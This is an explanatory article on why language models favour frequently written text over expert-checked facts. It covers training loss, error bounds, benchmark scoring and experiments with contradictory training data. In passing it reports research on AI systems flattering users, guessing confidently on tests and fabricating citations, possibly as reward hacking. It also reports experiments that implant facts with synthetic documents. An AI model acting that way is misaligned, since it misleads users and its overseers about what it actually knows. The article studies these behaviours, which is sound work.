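# How language models weigh statistically probable text against expert-verified knowledge

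## How models learn from text, and what counts as verified

A large language model is a computer program that calculates the probability of each possible continuation of a passage. A chatbot builds its answers by picking continuations one small piece at a time. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing that includes encyclopaedia articles and clinical guidelines alongside forum posts and advertising, so a model first learns what people tend to write.

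The most probable text usually agrees with what experts have checked. Nearly every document that names the capital of France, for example, names Paris. But people also repeat mistakes, leave facts unrecorded and keep quoting findings that later research has overturned, and then the most probable text differs from the best-checked text. The quantity that training minimises helps explain what a model does in those cases.

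### Tokens and the training loss

Software first splits text into tokens, which *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* describes as units such as words, word fragments and punctuation. A common word is usually one token, while a rare drug name may be four or five. At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of entries or more.

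To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the standard rule:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For the text "aspirin thins blood", the formula multiplies the probability of "aspirin" by the probability of "thins" after "aspirin" and the probability of "blood" after "aspirin thins". The rule is exact, because any probability over sequences factors this way. A model therefore only has to estimate what comes next, rather than score a finished statement.

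Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve those estimates, as measured by cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61, in units called nats. Cross-entropy is the average of these losses. Minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the probability that the model gives to the training text as a whole. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out this equivalence formally.

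That calculation does not account for whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their distribution. A token from a retracted paper counts the same as a token from the retraction notice.

### Why the loss favours frequency matching

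Suppose that 100 training passages answer the same question in the same context. Seventy repeat a common misconception and 30 state the expert finding. Treat each answer as a single token, and let x be the probability that the model gives to the misconception. The average cost per answer is then

−0.70 ln x − 0.30 ln(1 − x)

The slope of this curve is −0.70/x + 0.30/(1 − x), which is zero only at x = 0.70, and the cost rises on either side. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the same formula for any share y in place of 0.70, with its lowest point at x = y. A few values show how steep the curve gets:

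| Probability on the misconception | Probability on the expert finding | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

The model in the last row is the one a patient would want, but it has the highest loss of the four. Its loss is only 0.11 nats on each of the 30 expert passages, but 2.30 on each of the 70 others. Training on these passages would move the model's probabilities away from the better answer and back towards 0.70 and 0.30. This is frequency matching, in which each competing answer gets a probability equal to its share of the training text.

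The third row matters too. A model that all but ignores the minority view also pays for it, so the loss does not by itself teach a model to side with the majority. (Whether users ever see the 30% is another matter, because a chatbot that always picks the most probable answer would give the misconception every time.)

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) splits cross-entropy into a constant and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data. In the example, the constant is 0.61, which no model can avoid, and the prediction in the last row adds 1.03. A model at the minimum is calibrated only to the text, meaning that 70% of the passages it gives a 70% chance do appear, whether or not they are correct.

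The example also assumes that all 70 passages make the same mistake, which is the harder case. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, notes that a frequency-matching model divides the probability of error among the different wrong answers. If the 70 passages gave seven different wrong answers, ten passages each, every wrong answer would get 0.10, and the expert finding, at 0.30, would be the most probable answer even if the model had no preference for truth.

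*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with how often each token followed a given string in their training corpus, counted using an index. A model able to represent any function would reach its lowest loss by predicting exactly those proportions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the gap was 0.0056 or less for 20% of the test strings. The sample deliberately mixed short and long, rare and frequent strings, so the 20% does not describe ordinary text. Many of the best fits were templates and boilerplate code with only one real continuation.

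Some strings occurred more than 10,000 times, yet the models still matched the frequencies of their continuations poorly, mostly where many different continuations were possible. Among frequent strings, the correlation between the spread of continuations and the size of the mismatch was 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The worst examples had far more spread than a two-way split between a misconception and a finding, so it's unclear how much this applies to the 70/30 case. The Pythia models are also much smaller than current commercial ones. Pretraining is best seen as pushing models toward matching frequencies, which they do closely in some contexts and poorly in others.

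### The same question in another context

All of the above holds for one context at a time, because a model learns a conditional distribution rather than one average answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* makes this point against the idea that such systems give "the average of the internet".

Suppose 80 of the 100 passages are forum posts, 68 of which contain the misconception, and the other 20 are from clinical guidelines, and 2 of those contain it. The totals are still 70 and 30. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of text apart still does best by assigning 0.70 to the misconception and 0.30 to the expert finding, with an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that can tell them apart does best by assigning 0.85 to the misconception after forum-like text and 0.90 to the expert finding after guideline-like text, which lowers its average loss to 0.40 nats. Minimising the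 same loss therefore raises the probability of the expert finding from 0.30 to 0.90, provided that the prompt reads like a guideline.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, and without addresses for the rest. They then tested the model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, using the same weights and questions but changing the address in front. It scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 54.7% with no address. An address works as a cue if training has linked it to a kind of text. A standard model, trained without addresses, scored almost the same when the researchers gave it addresses invented to suit each test, with its average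 over ten tests going from 55.7% to 55.8%.

Web addresses are an unusually clear cue. In ordinary text, a model would have to rely on vocabulary, tone and format. Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models do this. In their account, reliable writers share features of style and belief, and a model can infer from the context which group of writers the text comes from.

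A model that can tell sources apart may not trust one more than another. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that used synthetic documents to implant facts in models and varied how credible the documents appeared. Apparent credibility made little difference to what the models learned, although replacing technical language with lay language made the implanting somewhat less effective. Style is also a poor substitute for checking the facts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests in which mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled models more often than mistakes in social media conversations.

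### What "verified" means

If a claim's frequency and tone don't show whether it has been checked, readers need information from outside the text. Here, a verified claim is one that a named person, body or procedure has checked against evidence at a stated date. Joshi and colleagues use a looser standard, calling text truthful if it is consistent with facts that most experts in the field accept. That standard is workable for many questions, but it doesn't specify who determined what most experts accept, or when.

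The kind of check varies widely. A clerk or an automatic import may simply have copied a database value from a source, so the record is only as reliable as the source and the copying. For a birth date, that may be the best check available. A single expert's judgement draws on an understanding of the particular case, which a database lacks, but nobody has repeated the check and another expert may disagree.

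To deal with this, the panel behind a consensus guideline weighs the studies together, often with the help of systematic reviews, which collect and grade all the research on a question. A systematic review takes 67 weeks of intensive work on average, according to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), so a guideline can already be behind the evidence when it is published.

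In a machine-checked proof, a program confirms that every step follows from stated axioms and definitions, so new data cannot overturn the result. But this only works for claims that someone can state formally, and a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

Outside mathematics, verification reflects what experts knew at the time, so a verified claim can turn out false. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) draws on systematic reviews in medicine and identifies 512 questions whose verdict changed over the years, although both the old and new verdicts were verified when reviewers published them. Experts also disagree at any one time, and even a source's trustworthiness is partly a matter of judgement. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark that sorts sources into three classes by trustworthiness, describes that quality as subjective and dependent on context. Unlike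 a claim that is merely common, a verified claim comes with a record of who checked it and how, which lets others check it again.

### Four ways in which probable and verified text diverge

In the 70/30 example, the training text contains the expert finding many times, but it contains a common misconception more often. A false answer that a model gives because people often write it is usually called an imitative falsehood. Training on more text with the same mix would not help, because the proportions would not change.

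A rarely stated fact may have no rival answer. A private person's birthday might appear only once, in an obituary, and a model can learn very little from one mention. Izzo found that many of the worst-fitting strings occurred only once or twice in the corpus. For those strings, the model put almost no probability on the continuation that had actually occurred and spread the probability over other plausible ones instead. The strings were fragments of ordinary prose, so this is an analogy for how models learn facts rather than a test of it. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. They also derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts that appear only once.

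Outdated facts were once verified, and they have had more years to collect citations, textbook paragraphs and web pages than the findings that replaced them. Anything published after the training text ends doesn't appear in it at all. *Facts Fade Fast* tested eight popular models on 512 questions and found, as expected, that they agreed better with the old verdicts than with the new ones. This measure is indirect, but the researchers also read the models' explanations and often found references to reviews many years old.

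Another result seems to point the other way. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed the year in questions about clinical guidelines so that a superseded version became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current versions. The researchers interpret this to mean that models store current knowledge much better than historical knowledge. But a model that ignored the year and always gave the current answer would also show this kind of drop. Together, the two tests suggest that a model can hold either version more strongly, depending on the topic and perhaps on how often people restated each one. They also suggest that it does not reliably connect a finding with its date.

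Invented details have no text to support them. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong, one of them the name of an investment fund. OpenAI describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all wrong. These are hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. Frequency still affects the form of the answer. The words "was born on" nearly always precede a date and hardly ever precede "I don't know", so a model can correctly predict that a date comes next but have no basis for choosing among 365 of them. That would explain why the answer changed each time. Invented details are hard to separate from errors about rarely stated facts, because a model that did not retain a fact in training also has no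 basis for choosing an answer.

### Where the two kinds of text compete

Pretraining is the first point of competition, and there the number of passages and their contexts largely decide the outcome.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. Any of these can raise the probability of a checked answer above its share of the training text. Post-training can also lower that probability. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

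The third is the moment of answering, when the weights are fixed and only the context can change. Retrieval works here by fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. This can give the model a current guideline, even one published after training ended, but that guideline competes with the model's parametric knowledge, meaning whatever the weights already hold on the subject.

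## What theory predicts about errors

A language model can produce false statements even if its training text contains none. Matching the frequencies of an entirely true body of text would give every false statement a probability of zero. But a model learns from a finite sample, so it has to leave some probability for statements that the sample did not contain, and many of those are false. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. Their argument does not depend on the model's architecture or on its producing one token at a time.

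### From generating statements to sorting them

Let V be the valid statements and E the errors in a finite set of plausible statements, with sizes |V| and |E|. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a distribution that contains only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Any such model can double as a classifier. To classify a statement, compare the model's probability for it with 1/|E|, and label it valid if the probability is higher and invalid otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked evenly from E. If m is the share of items that the classifier mislabels, then

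err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong statements than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof handles the two kinds of mislabelling separately. When the classifier labels an error valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

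The argument needs one more step for valid statements that the classifier labels invalid. Suppose the statements below the threshold make up 20% of real text. The classifier rejects them all, so it gets 10% of the test wrong this way, because only half the test items are valid. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its probability below the threshold. The valid statements there can hold very little of that 20%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be on errors. If the model is miscalibrated, the 20% can be off by δ, which is why the formula subtracts δ.

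The theorem's lower bound can be close to the actual error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose 1,000 people are all mentioned equally often, and each statement gives one person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training sample covers 800 of the people. A calibrated model gives each of their birthdays a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. Each of those guesses gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including 200 true ones. It therefore mislabels 10% of the test. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 0.197, and the actual rate is 0.199.

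### Why pretraining keeps models calibrated

In the example, δ is zero by construction. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero in real models too. If the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the text but get only 75% of the model's probability, then multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the rest so that the total stays at 1, lowers the cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier has size δ, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should not finish training with a large δ.

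This is a weak kind of calibration. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would also have a δ of zero, even though its probabilities would not distinguish true statements from false ones.

As evidence of calibration, the 2025 preprint from OpenAI reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2023) include the same chart in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which the preprint extends, but they point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates. The theorem requires calibration over generated statements, which the chart supports but does not establish.

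### Facts that appear exactly once

Nobody can look up m for a real training corpus, but we can use a count in its place for what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts. An arbitrary fact is one you can't work out from other facts using a rule, such as a stranger's birthday. The fact that 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. In the formal version, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question.

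The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten training statements give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and those of two private people once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, because the denominator is the number of statements, not people. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the original framework works with the meaning of statements, so their wording does not matter.

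Singletons indicate how much the sample has missed. The idea is Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its birthday does not appear in the other nine. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further statements from the same source should contain a birthday not in the sample. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and the singleton rate is its Good–Turing estimate. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.

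If the training text never gave a fact, training can't have favoured the right answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn only after training had finished. If the classifier accepts few dates for an unseen person, it will usually reject the true one, but if it accepts many, it will let in false ones. On average, it mislabels at least half of the test items on unseen facts, so twice its error rate, 2m, is at least the missing mass, give or take sampling error. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

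The errors counted by this bound concern facts missing from the training text. The bound would still hold if a model memorised every singleton, because singletons are used only to estimate how many facts are missing. The common summary, that models make things up about facts they have seen once, describes a different kind of error. Models may well make that error too, but it would be a failure of memory, additional to the errors the bound counts.

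### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, the full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364, and the 2 in the numerator is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and a calibrated model, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%.

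The theorem also gives an upper bound for one calibrated learner, which memorises every birthday in its training text and guesses uniformly when it has to supply one it has not seen. Its error rate is at most 20.1% in this case. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore close to the lower bound.

The third term depends on the size of the sample, and for small samples it swamps everything else:

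| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

A negative bound is uninformative, since no error rate is below zero. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound becomes positive at around 330,000 examples. This threshold reflects the limits of the proof, and a model trained on 10,000 birthdays may still make plenty of errors. *Innovation* (2026) derives a different bound that does not depend on the size of the corpus and is still informative in some cases where Kalai and Vempala's original bound is not. Its guarantee is weaker by a factor of K + 1, where K is the constant in its assumption about how sparse true statements are.

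The 18% applies to a pretrained model, not a chatbot, and assumes that questions come in the same mix as the training examples, with celebrities coming up far more often than obscure people. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors. The calculation also assumes a fixed date format, and a chatbot has gone through post-training, which can change δ a great deal.

### Tests in small models

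Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears once in the training data a "monofact". As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

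A slope of one half does not violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. At 10,000 examples, the 2026 formula would not have constrained the error rate in any case. The simpler 2023 bound, which leaves out prompts and abstentions, has a much smaller sampling term of 7/√N, or 0.07 here.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Miao and Kearns made models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-small, an early and very small language model, on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The rate of false generated statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. This is the tradeoff the theorem describes, because the model gave too much probability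 to some of the facts it had learned and so had less left for guesses.

The timing of repetition mattered in ways that the theory does not predict. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, where early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. All of these models are very small by current standards, and the facts were artificial. The published version lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, so the paper isn't entirely independent of the theory it supports.

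### What "inevitable" applies to

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In the example of the 1,000 people, the model could move the 0.2 probability it gives to guessed birthdays to "I don't know". It would then make no errors, and its δ would be 0.2, which cancels the bound. OpenAI's preprint gives a cruder example, a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem rules out a model that has gaps in its knowledge, is calibrated to its training text and makes no errors.

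Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve this problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in the text, but other people's admissions of ignorance don't show what the model itself doesn't know. Developers have to break the calibration deliberately, which is one purpose of post-training. This may narrow the range of valid output the model can produce. The preprint cites theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output.

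### Misconceptions and invented references

The assumption of error-free text makes the result stronger in one way, because it shows that clean data would not be enough to prevent errors. It also makes the theorem of little use for explaining common misconceptions. In the earlier 70/30 example, nothing is a singleton, so the singleton bound is zero, even though a frequency-matching model is usually wrong. OpenAI's preprint classes such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" and does not treat them formally, on the grounds that the statistics are self-evident. The frequency-matching argument is more useful than the singleton bound for understanding how models weigh popular answers against verified ones, because the singleton bound is about facts that hardly anyone has written down.

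Invented book and article references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder for the theory to explain. Publishers and authors want people to notice their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other papers' reference lists, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references.

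This is consistent with the theorem, since a lower bound allows any number of additional errors, but something else must be producing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Their general theorem covers poor models as well as missing facts. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it makes the same prediction for both, because both end in "out of". One should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time. Better models fix errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Reasoning can't supply a missing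 fact, however, such as a birthday that was never recorded.

Poor storage may not fully explain errors in references either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models, covering four stages of training, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained an invented or misused reference rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the last stage. The rise was not significantly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones. Across all the questions, asking for citations in the prompt raised the chance for post-trained models from 34% to 74%, with no change to their weights.

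Pretrained models fabricate few references partly because they seldom cite anything. But a model's stored knowledge can't explain why rewording the prompt sharply raises the fabrication rate. Naboulsi leaves open whether post-training rewards taught the models to fabricate, or whether they were just following an instruction to supply references.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which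 "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

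The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. A penalty of 0 gives t = 0 (always guess), a penalty of 1 gives 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.) Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

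Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state how answers are scored, which they call an open rubric. A model can't adapt to an unstated penalty, and the right amount of caution depends on the situation. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym does less damage than one about a lift's weight limit.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA with and without a consistency check to see how scoring affects the case for a safer system. In the check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table gives scores without the check and then with it.

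| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. The penalised score is correct answers minus errors, so the first two columns also show that GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while it lost seven correct answers in every hundred questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check despite the large drop in errors.

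The middle column complicates the case for open rubrics. The check already improves the scores of all four models under a penalty that the prompt does not mention, so the penalty makes the check worthwhile whether or not the prompt states it. Stating the penalty also made the models more cautious without the check, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. They were still not cautious enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

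The experiment also does not show that benchmarks made these models guess, because it compares ways of using finished models without retraining any of them under a different scoring rule. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that developers choose data, methods and models that score well, which is plausible but remains an argument about incentives.

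### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Open rubrics work only if a model has some idea of its chance of being right and acts on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and gives the same caveat, that the rule rewards a model for acting on its chance of being right but doesn't help it estimate that chance.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that twelve small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) responded to the offer of abstention but hardly at all to the stakes set by a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, the higher threshold made the models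 abstain slightly less. Even when the prompt included the probability that a model's answer was correct, the model's choice barely depended on the threshold.

The larger models in the SimpleQA experiment did better, abstaining more at higher thresholds in all cases but one. Size or training may explain the difference. *I-CALM* (2026), which Moon also cites, found that answers depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

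One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line. When the conversion was based on one set of questions and tested on another, the method could do worse than never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that training can collapse when an error-penalised score is used as the reward.

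This analysis leaves out ordinary use, because people rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that behaves well under every stated penalty for wrong answers still has to guess which penalty applies when a patient asks about a drug dose without mentioning one.

### The objection from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on incentives altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has to produce some continuation, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is rather than knowledge. On this view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, and only an external check can prevent false answers. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate component that compares claims with a structured store of facts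 and forces the system to abstain when a claim fails this check. They report that the system abstained with perfect precision.

In the pretraining half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, errors are also a by-product of fitting text, whatever the architecture, so replacing the transformer would not help a calibrated model. Moon's small models also fit the view of abstention as a learned phrase quite well. But the success of an external checker does not rule out useful information inside the model. GPT-5's consistency check used no outside facts, only the model's own answers and its judgement of whether they agreed, and it removed about two-thirds of the errors. So the model's output carries information about when it is likely to be wrong. It can't carry much about mistakes the model makes the same way every time, and a misconception that dominates the training text is likely to be one of those.

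## Training experiments with contradictory claims

Frequency matching would give the expert finding in the 70/30 example a probability of 0.30. Real training might produce a higher or lower probability, but this is hard to test with web text because nobody knows exactly how often each version of a claim appears in it. Some researchers have therefore written their own training text, which contains contradictory versions of a claim in known proportions. They train a model on it and check which version gets the higher probability.

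### Scoring the right answer against every wrong one

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems and put each one into the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of the same type. The models were small transformers trained from scratch, so they had no other knowledge of mathematics.

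The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This favours the correct solution because the probability of error is split among many wrong solutions, as in the earlier example of seven different wrong answers. With ten possible errors, a model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong gives 0.50 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each error, which makes the correct solution ten times as probable as any single error.

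Krestnikov's alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that the generating program could have made:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

In the example, this is 0.50/(0.50 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A frequency-matching model scores 50% however many errors are possible, so 50% is the null value expected from a model with no preference. The sum can be calculated only because a program wrote the errors and can list them all, an average of 12 per problem.

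The table compares the summed share with pair accuracy, which is how often the correct solution had a lower average loss than the one error in the corpus.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

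An 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, 9 points above the null of 50%. Pair accuracy was 37 points above 50%, so the effect looked about four times as large by that measure.

Small models give some probability to strings that never occurred in training, and the summed share counts many of those strings as errors, so the low shares in the first three rows don't mean that small models preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters still gave about a third of its probability to wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for one with 86 million. This effect could hide a small preference for correct answers. On a second corpus, built with a different generator, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

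### One consistent false rule

Correct solutions had no advantage over false solutions that followed a single rule. Their share, 48.8%, was slightly below the null because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among problems whose solutions were equally long, the share was 49.3%.

The model usually favored the false rule's solution once that rule supplied most of the solutions. When the rule supplied 60% of them, the model gave the false solution the higher probability on 72% of problems, and when it supplied 80%, the model did so on 90% of problems. These figures count problems rather than measure probability, so they don't show that the model exaggerated the majority. Large numbers of random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct solution a 20%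 share, but its actual share was 36.1%.

The difference also appeared in the text the models generated. The 86-million-parameter model, choosing the most probable token at each step, solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. Part of this gap can be explained without a preference for truth, because random errors split the remaining probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can still be the most probable.

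A popular misconception resembles the false rule more than it resembles random errors, because the people who repeat it all write roughly the same thing. Krestnikov tested consistent falsehoods in Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, so that, for example, every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs. These paragraphs are closer to ordinary writing than the mathematics problems are, but consistently swapped names are still an unusual kind of falsehood, and the original and altered paragraphs were rarely the same length.

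### Compression and predictable errors

The proposed explanation was that training might favour correct answers because they compress better than random errors. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, since cross-entropy measures the length of a code built from the model's predictions. Correct solutions all follow from a compact set of rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. The solutions of a single false rule also follow from a compact set of rules, so they would take about as little space to store as correct ones.

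If that were right, the preference should grow as the false system becomes longer to describe. Krestnikov tested this in two experiments, and neither supported it. In the first, false answers to each type of problem followed one of several rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the summed share stayed at 48%. In the second, a single false rule added a number from a table of between 1 and 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but the summed share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

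Both increases came from how the usual comparison treats probability split among several answers. A model that had not learned the table spread its guesses over the entries, and the comparison counted this in favor of the correct answer. The paper withdraws both experiments as evidence for compression.

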